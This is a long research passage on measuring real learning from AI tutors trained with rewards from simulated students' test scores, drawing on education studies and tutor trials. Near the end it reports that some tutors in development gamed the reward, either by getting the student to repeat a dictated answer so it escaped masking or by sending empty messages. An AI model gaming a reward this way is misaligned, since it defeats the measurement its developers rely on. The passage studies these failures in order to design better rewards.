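Applying this to an AI tutor requires some inference, since a frozen student doesn't decide how hard to study. The tutor adapts to the reward instead, so the relevant difficulty is how hard it is for the tutor to produce any success on unseen problems. Suppose a weak student fails every held-out item, whatever the tutor does. All eight dialogues in a group then score zero, which provides no training signal. A test on the problem just taught would at least separate the more helpful dialogues from the less helpful ones.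 This is a reason to use same-problem tests early in training, or with weak students, and to move to held-out items once some dialogues lead to success on them.

Testing simulated students also costs little, so a developer can ask far more questions after each lesson than a school could. On Lazear's reasoning, this strengthens the case for keeping the questions secret.

### Rewards based on rank

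*Pay for Percentile* (Barlevy and Neal, 2012) proposes a way to pay teachers without comparing one year's scores with the next, so tests don't need to reuse similar questions for that purpose. Each pupil belongs to a comparison set, for instance pupils elsewhere who had similar scores a year earlier. They all take the same test at the end of the year, and the teacher's pay depends on each pupil's rank in the set.

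If a pupil beats seven of ten comparable pupils, the teacher earns credit for 70%. The ranking would stay the same if the next test were so hard that everyone lost 20 marks. The authorities can therefore write a completely new test every time without working out how its difficulty compares with the last one. Old papers are then no longer a useful guide to the questions, and nobody can gain by tampering with the scale. Barlevy and Neal prove that under certain conditions the scheme leads teachers to choose the best level of effort for society.

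Field trials of the formula have had mixed results. *Pay by Design* reports that in 216 schools in western China, teachers paid by percentile did better than those paid for their class's average score or average gain. In Tanzania, *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs* (Mbiti, Romero and Schipper, 2023) found that percentile pay and a simpler system of proficiency targets both raised scores. In an earlier version of the study, *Left Behind by Optimal Design*, Mbiti and colleagues judged the simpler system at least as effective and saw some signs that percentile pay favoured the strongest pupils. These trials compared ways of turning scores into pay, so they don't settle whether new questions each year would reduce item-teaching.

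Barlevy and Neal wrote about schools, but the groups of eight dialogues in TutorRL's training already work much like their comparison sets. If all eight students take the same new test problem, its difficulty largely cancels out. Developers could therefore write a new test problem for every group, without calibrating or reusing it.

New problems can still be of the same kind, however. If a generator changes only the prices and discounts in the jacket problem, the tutor can keep drilling the same rule. Drilling stops being rewarded only if the problems also vary in structure.

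Ranks also can't show whether pupils as a whole are learning more, because the average rank stays the same however much they learn. Barlevy and Neal suggest in a 2011 version of their paper that authorities track real progress with a separate test that has no stakes. A developer who constantly changes a tutor's test problems would have a similar reason to keep a fixed set of audit items, since a falling average reward might only mean that the problems had become harder.

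## Teaching whose benefits show only on later or different tests

Audit items can show whether a gain extends beyond the rewarded questions, but not whether it lasts if students take them at the end of the lesson. Psychologists have often found that the practice method that produces the best scores during a lesson produces the worst scores a week or a month later. Similarly, university professors whose students do best in the current course can leave them less prepared for the next one. The main contrary evidence comes from schoolteachers, whose effect on test scores predicts how much their pupils earn as adults.

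### Blocked and mixed practice

In an experiment published in 2007, Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor taught college students to find the volumes of four unusual solids. Each formula multiplies πr²h, where r is a radius and h a height, by a fixed number: 1/2 for a wedge, 2/3 for a spherical cone, 4/3 for a spheroid and 7/3 for a half cone. Some students practised in blocks, finishing all the problems on one solid before starting the next. Others did the same problems in mixed order, which is called interleaving. All the students saw the full solution straight after each problem.

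During practice, the blocked group solved 89% of the problems and the mixed group 60%. On a test one week later, the blocked group solved 20% and the mixed group 63%. A teacher who chose between the methods based on practice scores would have picked the less effective one.

The reason may be that the formulas use nearly the same arithmetic for every solid, so the hard part is remembering which number goes with which shape. After the first problem in a block of wedges, a student can keep halving πr²h without looking at the shape, whereas a mixed set requires the student to identify each solid and recall its number, as on the test.

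Rohrer and Hartwig (2023), in *Spaced and Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, make the same argument about ordinary school mathematics. If a bug crawls 24 cm east and then 7 cm north, students need Pythagoras's theorem to find how far it is from its start, but the question doesn't mention a triangle. Students who get this question just after a lesson on the theorem don't have to work out that the theorem applies. American Educator's *Interleaving in Math* (2020) adds a bug that flies 48 miles east and then 6 miles west. Subtraction gives the answer, 42 miles, but a student halfway through a block of Pythagoras problems may well square the numbers. A tutor that sets one discounted-jacket problem after another has the same weakness, because its student never has to decide whether to divide by 0.8 or by 1.2.

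Blocked practice is normal in schools. Rohrer and Hartwig describe a review of six popular American seventh-grade textbooks, which found that students could solve 55% to 86% of the practice problems by the method they had just used.

Mixing also spreads out the problems of each kind, and spacing alone helps people remember. Taylor and Rohrer separated the two effects in another experiment by giving both groups the same spacing. They taught fourth-graders four rules for finding the number of faces, edges, corners and angles of a prism from the number of sides of its base. The blocked group did better immediately after practice, but a day later the mixed group scored 77% and the blocked group 38%. The children's mistakes suggested that mixing had helped them match each question to its rule.

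### Performance and learning

Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, distinguish performance from learning, which teachers easily confuse. Performance is what someone can observe during teaching or right after it, and it may be temporary. Learning is a relatively permanent change that supports long-term retention and transfer.

Learning can happen without an immediate improvement in performance. In a classic experiment from 1930, rats explored a maze for ten days without finding any food and kept making many errors. When the researchers introduced food on the eleventh day, the rats' errors soon fell to about the level of rats that had found food there from the start, because they had already been learning the maze.

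Practising the exact task on the test isn't always the best preparation even for that task. In a 1978 study that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, some children practised throwing beanbags at a target three feet away, while others practised from two and four feet. When everyone later threw from three feet, the children who had never practised at that distance were more accurate. Throwing is a motor skill, and the result may not carry over to algebra. If it does, a tutor preparing a student for a later test of one problem might do best to teach several others.

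In these terms, the post-dialogue tests used to train TutorRL and Sherpa measure performance, since a frozen student keeps nothing from the lesson.

### Mixed practice in classrooms

Rohrer and three colleagues tested mixed practice on a larger scale in a trial published in 2020. *An Efficacy Study of Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, a summary by the US Institute of Education Sciences, which funded the trial, reports that 787 seventh-graders in 54 Florida classes took part. The researchers randomly assigned each class to worksheets with mostly blocked or mostly mixed problems. Both groups got the same problems over about four months and then completed the same mixed review. On an unannounced test a month later, the mixed group scored 61% and the blocked group 38%, a difference of 0.83 standard deviations.

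The What Works Clearinghouse (2020), a federal service that evaluates education research, gave *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* its highest rating for design. The result is more striking because both groups had a review shortly before the test, which gave even the blocked group some practice in choosing a method.

But every teacher reported that the mixed worksheets took longer, a caveat that Matuschak, a designer of learning tools, quotes in notes on the trial. The researchers did not measure the time, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from extra work. For a tutor with a fixed number of turns, the gain per minute may matter more than the gain per problem.

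The effect was also much smaller in a larger study. Matlen (2026), in *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, reports preliminary results from a replication with 813 sixth- and seventh-graders in eight school districts, who worked on an online platform for a full year. Four weeks after their last assignment, the mixed group led by 0.18 standard deviations, just short of statistical significance. A lead of 0.83 would move an average student to about the 80th percentile, and a lead of 0.18 to about the 57th. The reason for the drop is unclear because the replication changed the platform, the length of the programme and the range of schools, and a third group of students has yet to be added.

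Both trials used the same kinds of problems for practice and testing, so they measured near transfer after a delay. *Interleaved practice enhances memory and problem-solving ability in undergraduate physics* (Samani and Pan, 2021) used harder tests. About 350 students in two lecture groups did homework three times a week. One group had blocked homework and the other mixed homework for four weeks, and then the groups swapped.

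Each half ended with a surprise test of three new problems, two of which required students to combine topics they had practised only separately. In one problem, for example, students had to use Faraday's law to help find the torque on a loop of wire in an MRI scanner, though nobody had taught them to combine the two topics.

| | Practice, blocked | Practice, mixed | Later test, blocked | Later test, mixed |
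|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volumes of solids | 89% | 60% | 20% | 63% |
| Physics, weeks 1–4 | 74% | 69% | 43% | 54% |
| Physics, weeks 5–8 | 76% | 67% | 27% | 47% |

In all three comparisons, the group that was behind during practice was ahead on the later test. The physics results also suggest that mixed practice helps with far transfer as well as memory.

The students rated the mixed homework as harder and thought they had learned less from it. A developer who replaced the post-dialogue test with students' ratings of the lesson would probably favour blocked practice too.

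The result can depend on how long researchers wait before testing. In an earlier experiment, Rohrer and Taylor (2006), in *The Effects of Overlearning and Distributed Practise*, compared ten problems in one session with the same ten split across two sessions a week apart. Students tested after one week did equally well under both schedules, but among those tested after four weeks, students who had split their practice did far better. In one of the classroom studies that American Educator describes, scores were 80% with mixed practice and 64% with blocked practice after a day, and 74% and 42% after a month.

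Mixing does not always help. In *Does Interleaved Practice Enhance Foreign Language Learning?*, Pan, Lovelett and colleagues (2019) taught beginners two Spanish past tenses that are easy to confuse. When all the training took place in one session, mixing the tenses gave no advantage on a test two days later, but it gave a substantial advantage when the training was spread over two weekly sessions. A single tutoring dialogue is closer to the one-session version, so a tutor may gain little from mixing within one conversation. Rohrer and Hartwig acknowledge that beginners may also need a few problems of one kind before they can benefit from a mixture.

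### A test that contains a lesson

Good teaching can make students better at learning new things, an ability that the psychologists Daniel Schwartz and John Bransford called "preparation for future learning." Even a delayed test of far transfer can miss this benefit, because it measures what students can already do. In *Inventing to prepare for future learning*, Schwartz and Martin (2004) found a way to measure this preparation while teaching statistics to ninth-graders.

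Schwartz and Martin had students compare outstanding results from different sports. Suppose one athlete's high jump is 20 cm above the average, and high jumpers typically differ from the average by 10 cm. Another athlete's long jump is 60 cm above the average, where the typical difference is 40 cm. The high jump is more exceptional because it is 2 typical differences above the average, while the long jump is 1.5. The researchers gave some students a method for making such comparisons and had them practise it. Others had to invent their own method and generally did not arrive at the standard one.

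A later test included a difficult problem that called for the standard method. For half the students in each group, an earlier question on the test included a worked example of that method. Among these students, those who had tried to invent a method were about twice as likely to solve the difficult problem as those who had practised one. The two groups did about equally well when they hadn't been given the worked example.

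An ordinary transfer item would have shown no difference between the two ways of teaching, but one group turned out to be better prepared to learn from the worked example. Schwartz and Martin's explanation is that students who struggle to invent a method notice what it has to take into account, such as how widely results vary, and can then see what each step of the worked example is for.

*Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* describes this as the difference between transferring knowledge "out" of a lesson to solve a problem and transferring it "in" to a new situation to help interpret it. Most tests measure only the first, because students taking them have no access to anything they could learn from.

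The jacket problem can be turned into a test of this kind. The worked example might show that a $100 coat costs 100 × 0.9 × 1.2, or $108, after a 10% cut followed by a 20% rise. A later question says that another coat costs $54 after the same two changes and asks for its original price, which is $50. The example doesn't show how to work backwards from the final price. A student who understands the multiplier can learn from the example that successive changes multiply, and then undo both at once, but a student who knows only "divide by one minus the rate" may get little from it. Some students also need to get the question without the example, because otherwise a higher score might only mean that students could already solve it.

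In Schwartz and Martin's study, inventing worked when lectures or other explanations followed it, so the result isn't an argument for withholding explanations. The order seems to matter. In *Practicing versus inventing with contrasting cases*, Schwartz, Chase and colleagues (2011) taught adolescents density and similar ideas. One group had the formula explained before working on a set of examples, while the other tried to invent it from the examples and heard the explanation afterwards. Both groups were equally good at using the formulas in word problems, but the students who tried inventing first were better at recognising the same kind of ratio in an unrelated topic, the stiffness of springs. Rewarding a tutor for students' performance on the word problems would therefore not have favoured either order.

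Simulated students may be poor subjects for such a test. A language model's original training data probably included the standard method many times, so a worked example may only trigger a method the model had already learned. The test results could then fail to show differences in how well a tutor prepared the model to learn.

### Professors at the US Air Force Academy

A follow-on course tests preparation for future learning on a much larger scale, because students have to learn new material using what an earlier professor taught them. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, measured this at the US Air Force Academy, where all students take the same core courses. The academy randomly assigns students to professors and gives every section of a course the same exams, so easier marking or better students are unlikely to explain why one professor's students do better.

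Professors whose students did well in the introductory mathematics course tended to have students who did worse in later mathematics, science and engineering courses. The differences in the introductory course were small. A calculus professor one standard deviation better than average at raising current marks improved them by about 0.05 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 52nd percentile. The direction of the result matters because an academy that promoted professors on their students' current marks would have tended to promote those who most harmed their students' later performance.

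In an earlier version of the study, Carrell and West found that students whose professors had higher rank, more experience and doctorates got lower marks in the current course but higher marks in the follow-on courses. They suggest that inexperienced instructors may keep closely to the material on the exam, while experienced ones go beyond it and give students a deeper understanding. They also suggest that teaching to the test may give students a false idea of their own ability, so they work less hard in the next course. The data can't separate these explanations, and only the first is about what students understood.

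In the Air Force study, students gave better ratings to professors who raised current marks. Michela Braga and two colleagues studied ratings at Bocconi University in Milan, which also assigned students to classes at random. In *Evaluating Students' Evaluations of Professors* (2014), they measured professors by their students' results in later courses and found that the more effective professors received worse ratings. Ratings also varied with the weather on the day students filled them in. These results are further evidence that students' immediate impressions can rank professors wrongly. They give less direct support to the Air Force finding about current marks, because the Bocconi study mainly compares ratings with later results.

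### Score gains and adult earnings

The strongest evidence for judging teachers by immediate scores comes from *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* (2014), in which Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff linked school records from a large American city to tax records for more than a million children. They estimated each teacher's value-added, meaning how far pupils' year-end scores exceeded what their earlier scores and backgrounds would predict.

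Pupils who had a teacher with high value-added were more likely to attend college and less likely to have children as teenagers. One year with a teacher who was one standard deviation higher in value-added raised earnings at age 28 by about 1.3%. If these teachers had raised scores mainly by drilling pupils on the test, it would be hard to explain why those pupils had higher earnings more than a decade later.

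Teachers and pupils aren't matched at random in ordinary schools, so Chetty and colleagues also looked at what happened when teachers moved. When a teacher with high value-added joined a grade, scores in that grade rose by about as much as the estimates predicted. The economist Jesse Rothstein has argued that pupils' preparation also tended to change when teachers moved, and that the estimates of long-term effects are less secure than they look. Chetty and colleagues dispute this. The Air Force study's design handles the matching problem better, but its outcome is narrower than earnings, which can reflect everything a child gained from a year with a teacher.

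A teacher's effect on scores faded quickly, even though the effect on earnings didn't. Only about half of the effect on scores remained after a year, and about a quarter after three or four years. A fading gain can still predict a lasting benefit in several ways, so the fading doesn't necessarily mean that pupils learned little of lasting value.

A lead on tests may disappear because other pupils catch up. A class that learns fractions a year early will be ahead on tests until everyone else learns them, and its lead will then vanish even though nobody has forgotten anything. The children who learned early may still have gained confidence or had more time for harder work.

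Teachers who raise scores may also improve things that later tests don't measure. In *How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings?* (2011), Chetty and colleagues studied a Tennessee experiment that randomly assigned children to kindergarten classes. They found that the effects of a better class on test scores faded in later grades, but effects on behaviour, such as effort and initiative, lasted longer, and the children earned more as adults. A delayed mathematics test would have missed much of this benefit.

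A score gain may combine lasting knowledge with test preparation that pupils soon forget. Suppose three teachers each raise their pupils' scores by 2 points through test practice, and by a further 2, 4 and 6 points respectively through understanding. If the points from practice fade within a year and the rest last, the pupils gain 4, 6 and 8 points at first and keep 2, 4 and 6. The immediate scores still rank the teachers correctly by how much their pupils retain.

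That ranking depends on teachers not teaching to the test. Chetty and colleagues note that the district did not reward teachers for test scores during the period they studied, and they warn that value-added might become less informative if it did. In the example, the weakest teacher could respond to a bonus by spending nearly all the time on test practice, adding 9 points that fade and 1 that lasts. This teacher's pupils would then show the largest year-end gain, 10 points, but keep the fewest points afterward.

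## What students of AI tutors can do alone, on new questions and later

Chetty and colleagues could follow pupils into adulthood because schools and tax authorities had kept records for decades. AI tutors are too new for their students to be followed that long, but several trials have tested students without the tutor, on questions they had not seen, and in one case a week later.

None of the tutors in these trials learned from a reward based on a post-dialogue test, as far as their developers have described them. Most were general-purpose models following written instructions. The trials therefore can't show what such a reward does to a tutor. They are better evidence about measuring learning, because several tested students both close to the lesson and further from it, and the results often differed.

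### Older computer tutors and the choice of test

Researchers had met the same problem with intelligent tutoring systems, an earlier generation of computer tutors that followed hand-written rules and gave hints while a student was still working on a problem. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) combined 50 evaluations that compared these systems with ordinary teaching. In the median evaluation, tutored students scored 0.66 standard deviations higher.

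The average effect depended heavily on the type of test. In the 38 evaluations that used only locally written tests, it was 0.73, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 77th. In the nine that used only standardized tests, it was 0.13, which would move the same student to the 55th.

That comparison isn't entirely fair, because the standardized test results came mostly from large studies of one product, Cognitive Tutor, in American school algebra. The product, the subject or the size of the studies could explain the lower figure. Three evaluations of Cognitive Tutor and its predecessor avoid this problem because they used both kinds of test on the same programme.

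| Evaluation | Effect on locally written tests | Effect on standardized questions |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra, 1997 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Grade 7, 2001 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Grade 8, 2002 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

The effect was smaller on the standardized questions every time, by a factor of two to four. This looks like score inflation, but differences between the tests could also explain it. The local tests asked students to solve problems, as the program had taught them to do, while the standardized ones were multiple choice and put more weight on recognizing the right answer. The 1997 researchers concluded that their tutor taught the harder skills well and did not harm the easier ones.

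A low score on an outside test is therefore evidence of shallow teaching only if that test covers what the tutor was supposed to teach. The pattern is also not limited to computers. Kulik and Fletcher cite an earlier review of mastery learning, in which students must show they have learned one unit before starting the next. The average effect of mastery learning was 0.57 on local tests and 0.29 on standardized ones.

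### Practice with the tutor and an exam without it

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in a Turkish high school. Some students practised mathematics with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which had instructions to guide students through a problem instead of solving it, and a third group had no AI. Both tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Everyone then took the same exam without AI.

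The blog Live in the Future reports that practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base than without AI, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while students who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as the group without AI.

These percentages are relative to the group without AI. If that group had averaged 40 marks out of 100 both times, the results would have looked like this:

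| | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 40 |
| GPT Base | 59 | 33 |
| GPT Tutor | 91 | about 40 |

A developer who relied on practice scores would have ranked the two tools correctly, since GPT Tutor was better both times, but would have been badly wrong about whether either tool was better than no tool.

Students can still ask for help during practice, so practice scores reflect lesson conditions more than post-dialogue test scores do. The difference is smaller for simulated students like Sherpa's, which can still see the tutor's messages during the test.

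GPT Tutor's results suggest that a rule against giving answers may not be enough to improve exam results. The rule seems to have prevented the harm, but students' practice scores more than doubled with no clear gain on the exam. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), including Alp Sungu, who also worked on the Turkish trial, call the reason unclear. They suggest that students may have lost interest once they realised the tutor would not give them the answers, but this doesn't fit easily with the very high practice scores.

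### From the same question to the next topic

LearnLM is a version of Gemini that Google fine-tuned for teaching conversations. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of it with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. The students were using Eedi, a mathematics platform whose short units of multiple-choice questions each cover one topic.

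A student who got the first question of a unit wrong received one of three kinds of support:

- a hint written in advance for that particular mistake
- a typed conversation with a human tutor
- a typed conversation with LearnLM, in which a human tutor approved, edited or replaced every message before the student saw it

Students then tried the same question again. Those who got it wrong a second time had two attempts at a new question on the topic. The next unit covered a different topic that built on the last one.

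The researchers randomly assigned each student to hints or tutoring, and each tutoring session to a human or LearnLM. The table gives success rates adjusted for students' earlier performance, with 95% credible intervals, which the researchers consider 95% likely to contain the true rate.

| Support | Same question again | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% (63.8 to 66.9) | 56.2% (54.2 to 58.2) |
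| Human tutor | 91.2% (88.5 to 93.6) | 60.7% (55.8 to 65.4) |
| LearnLM, supervised | 93.0% (90.4 to 95.3) | 66.2% (61.1 to 71.2) |
| None needed | – | 69.0% (67.9 to 70.1) |

On the same question, tutoring beat hints by 26 to 28 percentage points. On the next topic, the lead was about 5 points for human tutors and 10 for LearnLM. Some of this drop is inevitable, because a new topic also requires knowledge that the conversation didn't cover. Even so, testing students only on the same problem would have greatly overstated what tutoring added.

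The repeated question would also have been nearly useless for choosing between LearnLM and human tutors. Over 90% of students got it right after a conversation with either, so there was little room for one to do better. LearnLM led by 1.8 points on that question and by 5.5 points on the next topic. The larger lead is uncertain, with an interval from −1.4 to 12.4 points, although the researchers put the probability that LearnLM was really ahead at about 94%.

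The last row of the table covers the occasions when students had got the previous topic right without support. After a session with LearnLM, students did almost as well on the next topic as on those occasions, trailing by 2.8 points (from 8.1 points behind to 2.3 ahead). Students of human tutors trailed by 8.3 points and students given hints by 12.9. The researchers think it 86% likely that LearnLM's students were still behind, so the result doesn't show that LearnLM closed the gap.

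There are a few reasons for caution about these figures. When a student cancelled a tutoring session before the first message, the researchers counted the session as a hint. Students didn't know whether they would get a human tutor or LearnLM, so this should not affect the comparison between the two, but the comparison with hints is no longer purely random. The 704 next-topic attempts that followed tutoring came from at most 74 students, so the real uncertainty may be larger than the intervals suggest. The researchers also counted only attempts made on the same day as the support, so the results don't show whether any effect lasted.

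Supervisors also shaped the tutoring in this trial. They sent about 74% of LearnLM's drafts unchanged and edited or rewrote the rest, most often to speed up the conversation. One supervisor described students who had found the answer and wanted to leave while LearnLM kept asking them to explain it. Training on a frozen student would not reward a tutor for learning when to stop, unless the designers made that student impatient.

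### New questions after an hour of tutoring

In the summer of 2026, researchers at Handshake AI ran a much larger trial, in which no human supervised the AI tutors. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,383 participants, mostly aged 18 to 23, who answered GRE-style questions. Each participant took a 27-question pre-test in either mathematics or verbal reasoning and reviewed their mistakes for five minutes. They then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching videos unrelated to the GRE, before taking a 27-question post-test.

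The study was designed to guard against misleading gains. Former GRE question writers wrote new questions for both tests, because the models might have seen old ones in training. The post-test covered the same concepts as the pre-test with different questions. Students were randomly assigned which set of questions they got first, so if one set was easier, it raised some students' gains and lowered others'.

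The human and AI tutors knew which pre-test questions a student had got wrong but never saw the post-test. The AI tutors' instructions also forbade them to speculate about its contents. Northcutt and colleagues describe these restrictions as precautions against reward hacking.

Nobody was training these tutors on the scores, so the precautions only had to stop a tutor from guessing at the test questions during a session. They would protect less in reinforcement learning, where a tutor could come to favour the GRE's usual topics and tricks without writing down a guess about the test.

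Students of the AI tutors gained 6.15 percentage points more than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 8.21), or between one and two extra correct answers out of 27. The advantage was 6.86 points in mathematics and 5.47 in verbal reasoning.

Students of AI tutors gained 0.58 points less than students of human tutors, with a 90% interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 more. The researchers had decided to call the two equivalent if the whole interval lay within about 4.1 points of zero, which it did. That margin is wide compared with the whole benefit of AI tutoring, which is about six points, but the interval is narrower and suggests human tutors were at most about two points better. For verbal reasoning alone, the researchers could not establish equivalence.

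The evidence on human tutors is also limited. The researchers analysed 1,971 transcripts of AI tutoring but only 135 of human tutoring, and one human tutor could teach several students. A different group of human tutors might have done noticeably better or worse.

This is good evidence that ordinary language models can teach people to answer questions they haven't seen. It is weaker evidence of understanding, because the post-test had the same format and covered the same concepts as the pre-test. Most of the post-test probably tested near transfer, in the sense used for the jacket problem.

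Some of the gain may also be exam technique. In a second study, expert tutors compared the AI models' lesson plans on five criteria, including how well a plan covered test-taking strategies. That criterion is sensible for GRE tutoring, since students hire a GRE tutor to get a better score, but the researchers were counting as good teaching something Koretz would look for as a source of score inflation. An audit test of the same mathematics in another format would show how much of the six points came from technique.

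The control group did no GRE work during the hour, so the 6.15 points include the effect of practising. Within the mathematics sessions, students who got more practice questions right tended to gain more. An hour of practice questions with written solutions and no tutor might have produced part of the gain.

Finally, students took the post-test straight after the tutoring, so it can't show how much they remembered later.

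### One week later

Oreopoulos and colleagues ran a trial in March 2026 with more than 6,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8 in Hamilton County, Tennessee, using NUMI, a mathematics platform they had built for the trial. Pupils watched a short video and practised for one class period, then took a four-question test about a week later.

The researchers made three random assignments for each pupil. One determined which of two topics the pupil practised, such as dividing fractions or working with percentages. Another determined whether a pupil who answered wrongly saw a worked solution or had an AI tutor that led them through the problem in steps and avoided giving the answer directly. The AI tutor also offered hints about how to begin.

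The last assignment placed some pupils under a mastery rule, which required them to get three questions in a row right before moving on. The others could move on when they liked. The researchers thought the rule would give pupils a reason to learn from the tutor, because a pupil who used the tutor only to get past one question would still have to solve the next one alone.

The delayed test had two questions on each topic, so every pupil was tested on the topic they had practised and on one they had not. The unpractised topic serves as a check, not a test of transfer, because a pupil who was just more careful or better at tests would do better on both topics.

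| | During practice | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the mastery rule, without AI | 28.7 points more likely to get three in a row | About zero |
| Effect of the AI tutor, under the mastery rule | 8.5 points more likely to be right on the attempt after a mistake | 3.1 points on the first practised exercise, about zero on its unpractised equivalent |

Immediate success and lasting learning differed most clearly under the mastery rule. The rule greatly increased the share of pupils who reached the platform's standard of mastery, but a week later, pupils under the rule remembered no more than pupils without it.

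Part of the explanation may be chance. A pupil who always has an even chance of getting each question right has a one in eight chance of three correct answers in a row within three questions, but about a one in two chance within ten. A rule that keeps pupils working until they manage a streak will therefore produce more streaks even if nobody learns. The data fit this to some extent. In the first exercise, pupils under the rule completed 4.6 more questions on average, but got only 1.2 more right. Oreopoulos and colleagues also mention forgetting and familiarity with similar questions, and their experiment can't separate these causes.

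A tutor rewarded for getting its student to three correct answers in a row could exploit chance by setting question after question, because each extra question gives the student another opportunity to complete a lucky streak. TutorRL and Sherpa avoided this particular weakness by fixing the number of test attempts at eight and using the share that were correct.

The AI tutor's results are more encouraging but much less certain. Among pupils under the mastery rule, those with the AI tutor got 40.2% of the delayed questions on the first exercise right, compared with 37.0% for those with worked solutions. The 95% interval for the difference runs from just below zero to a little over six points (p = 0.065). The researchers focused on the first exercise because nearly everyone reached it, which is reasonable, but it was one of several results they could have emphasised. Without the mastery rule,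 the AI tutor had almost no effect on the delayed test.

An effect of three points is small, but practising the first exercise without the AI tutor or the mastery rule improved pupils' scores on it by only about four points. If the AI effect is real, the tutor nearly doubled what pupils retained from that part of the lesson.

In the first exercise, pupils with the AI tutor completed fewer questions than those with worked solutions, by about one without the mastery rule and nearly three with it. After a mistake, pupils under the rule took almost three minutes longer to reach their next correct answer with the tutor than without it, but needed about one fewer attempt. A developer who rewarded the tutor for the number of questions completed would have trained it out of this slower approach, which may have been what helped pupils.

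The test questions were new to the pupils but of the same kind they had practised. The trial therefore measured near transfer after a week, and it can't distinguish a pupil who understood percentages from one who remembered a procedure. With only four questions, the test could also have missed modest effects.

### Students who don't use the tutor

In all these trials, students used a tutor for a set period. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed schools for two years as pupils used Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor. The gains resembled those from practising on Khan Academy without AI. One likely reason is that pupils rarely used the tutor. Although 96% tried it, the median pupil sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most of the messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

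A simulated student cannot leave early. It reads every message and replies at each turn until the conversation ends, so a reward based on its test results doesn't reflect whether a real student would have stayed. This problem is separate from teaching to the test, and better test problems would not fix it. Even a tutor rewarded on far transfer after a month could be one that most children close after two messages.

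### How rarely researchers measure learning

The review by Adak and colleagues, which covers research through August 2026, shows how unusual these trials are. In 61 of its 88 studies, the strongest evidence concerned the tutor's components or the quality of its teaching, rather than anything the student did afterwards. Ten studies measured learning in people, and of those only the Tennessee trial met the reviewers' criterion for transfer or delayed retention.

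The count is a little too pessimistic, because the review leaves out the Turkish trial and the LearnLM trial, and StudentBench appeared after the review closed. The LearnLM trial's questions on the next topic would test transfer by most definitions. But adding these studies would make little difference, because none tested students on a changed kind of problem weeks after the lesson.

According to the review's coding, 15 of the 88 studies trained or optimised a model specifically for tutoring, and only one of those 15 measured human learning. That study, by Chung and colleagues, trained a system to choose the next practice problem rather than to hold a better conversation.

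TutorRL is among the other 14. No study in the review compared people taught by the same tutor before and after the tutor was trained with a post-dialogue test as its reward, so none can show whether such a reward leads tutors to teach people to the test.

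## A tutor rewarded on an unseen variant of the problem

In October 2026, Macina and colleagues released Eduardo, a family of tutors trained with a simulated student. The tutor's reward depends on how well the student does after the dialogue on a held-out variant of the tutored problem. To compare this with a narrower reward, the researchers also trained a version whose student was tested on the tutored problem itself.

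### Writing and checking the variants

The researchers began with 10,000 training problems and 500 test problems from Big-Math, the collection TutorRL also used. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each problem with new numbers, a new story or both, but kept the structure of the solution. For example, one problem is to find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, and the answer is 53. In the variant, the number is 34,034 and the answer is 50.

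The same model then solved each variant in a fresh session, without seeing its intended answer, and the researchers kept the variant only if the two answers matched. Next, the frozen student (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as in TutorRL) tried each original and variant 16 times without a lesson. The researchers rejected a variant if the student solved it more than 75% of the time, or if its solve rate differed from the original's by more than 37.5 percentage points. Nearly 99% of the problems had a usable variant. The researchers then removed pairs that the student never or nearly always solved, which left 8,671. In the training pairs, the student solved 28.9% of the originals and 28.0% of the variants, so the rewriting kept the average difficulty about the same.

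These checks establish that a variant has a correct answer and a suitable difficulty, but not whether it needs the same method or how much of the old working a student can reuse. In the example above, 85,085 is 5 × 17,017 and 34,034 is 2 × 17,017. A student whose notes contain the first factorisation (5, 7, 11, 13 and 17) only has to replace the 5 with a 2.

### Hiding the tutor's words

During the test, the student sees its own messages from the conversation, but each of the tutor's messages is replaced by "(hidden)". The tutor's explanation can therefore raise the score only if it led the student to write something useful. In the jacket example, the student would no longer see the tutor's "divide by 0.75" but would still see its own "60 is 0.75 of the old price, so I divide".

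During development, some tutors got around the masking by telling the student the answer and asking it to repeat it, so that the answer appeared in the student's unmasked messages. Other tutors sent messages with no content and were rewarded for the gain that the student's own attempts would have produced anyway.

A dialogue also has to meet two pass-or-fail conditions. Another language model, Qwen3.6-27B, judges each condition three times, and the majority decides.

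- The tutor must not hand over the solution. It fails if it states the final answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has attempted anything, or sets out the whole path so that only arithmetic remains. Phrasing a hint as a question is no defence. "What do you get when you factor out x?" counts as naming the step.
- The tutor must be correct. It fails if it makes a false statement, rejects a correct step or leaves a student's mistake standing. This condition also covers dictating words for the student to repeat.

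Unlike TutorRL's developers, Macina and colleagues did not have to balance the penalty against the reward, because the answer to the tutored problem is useless on a variant. They could therefore use one fixed penalty for all their tutors, which range from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters.

### The reward

Let p be the student's solve rate on the variant without a lesson, and q its solve rate after one. The learning gain is

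g = (q − p) / (1 − p) if q is greater than p,

g = q − p otherwise.

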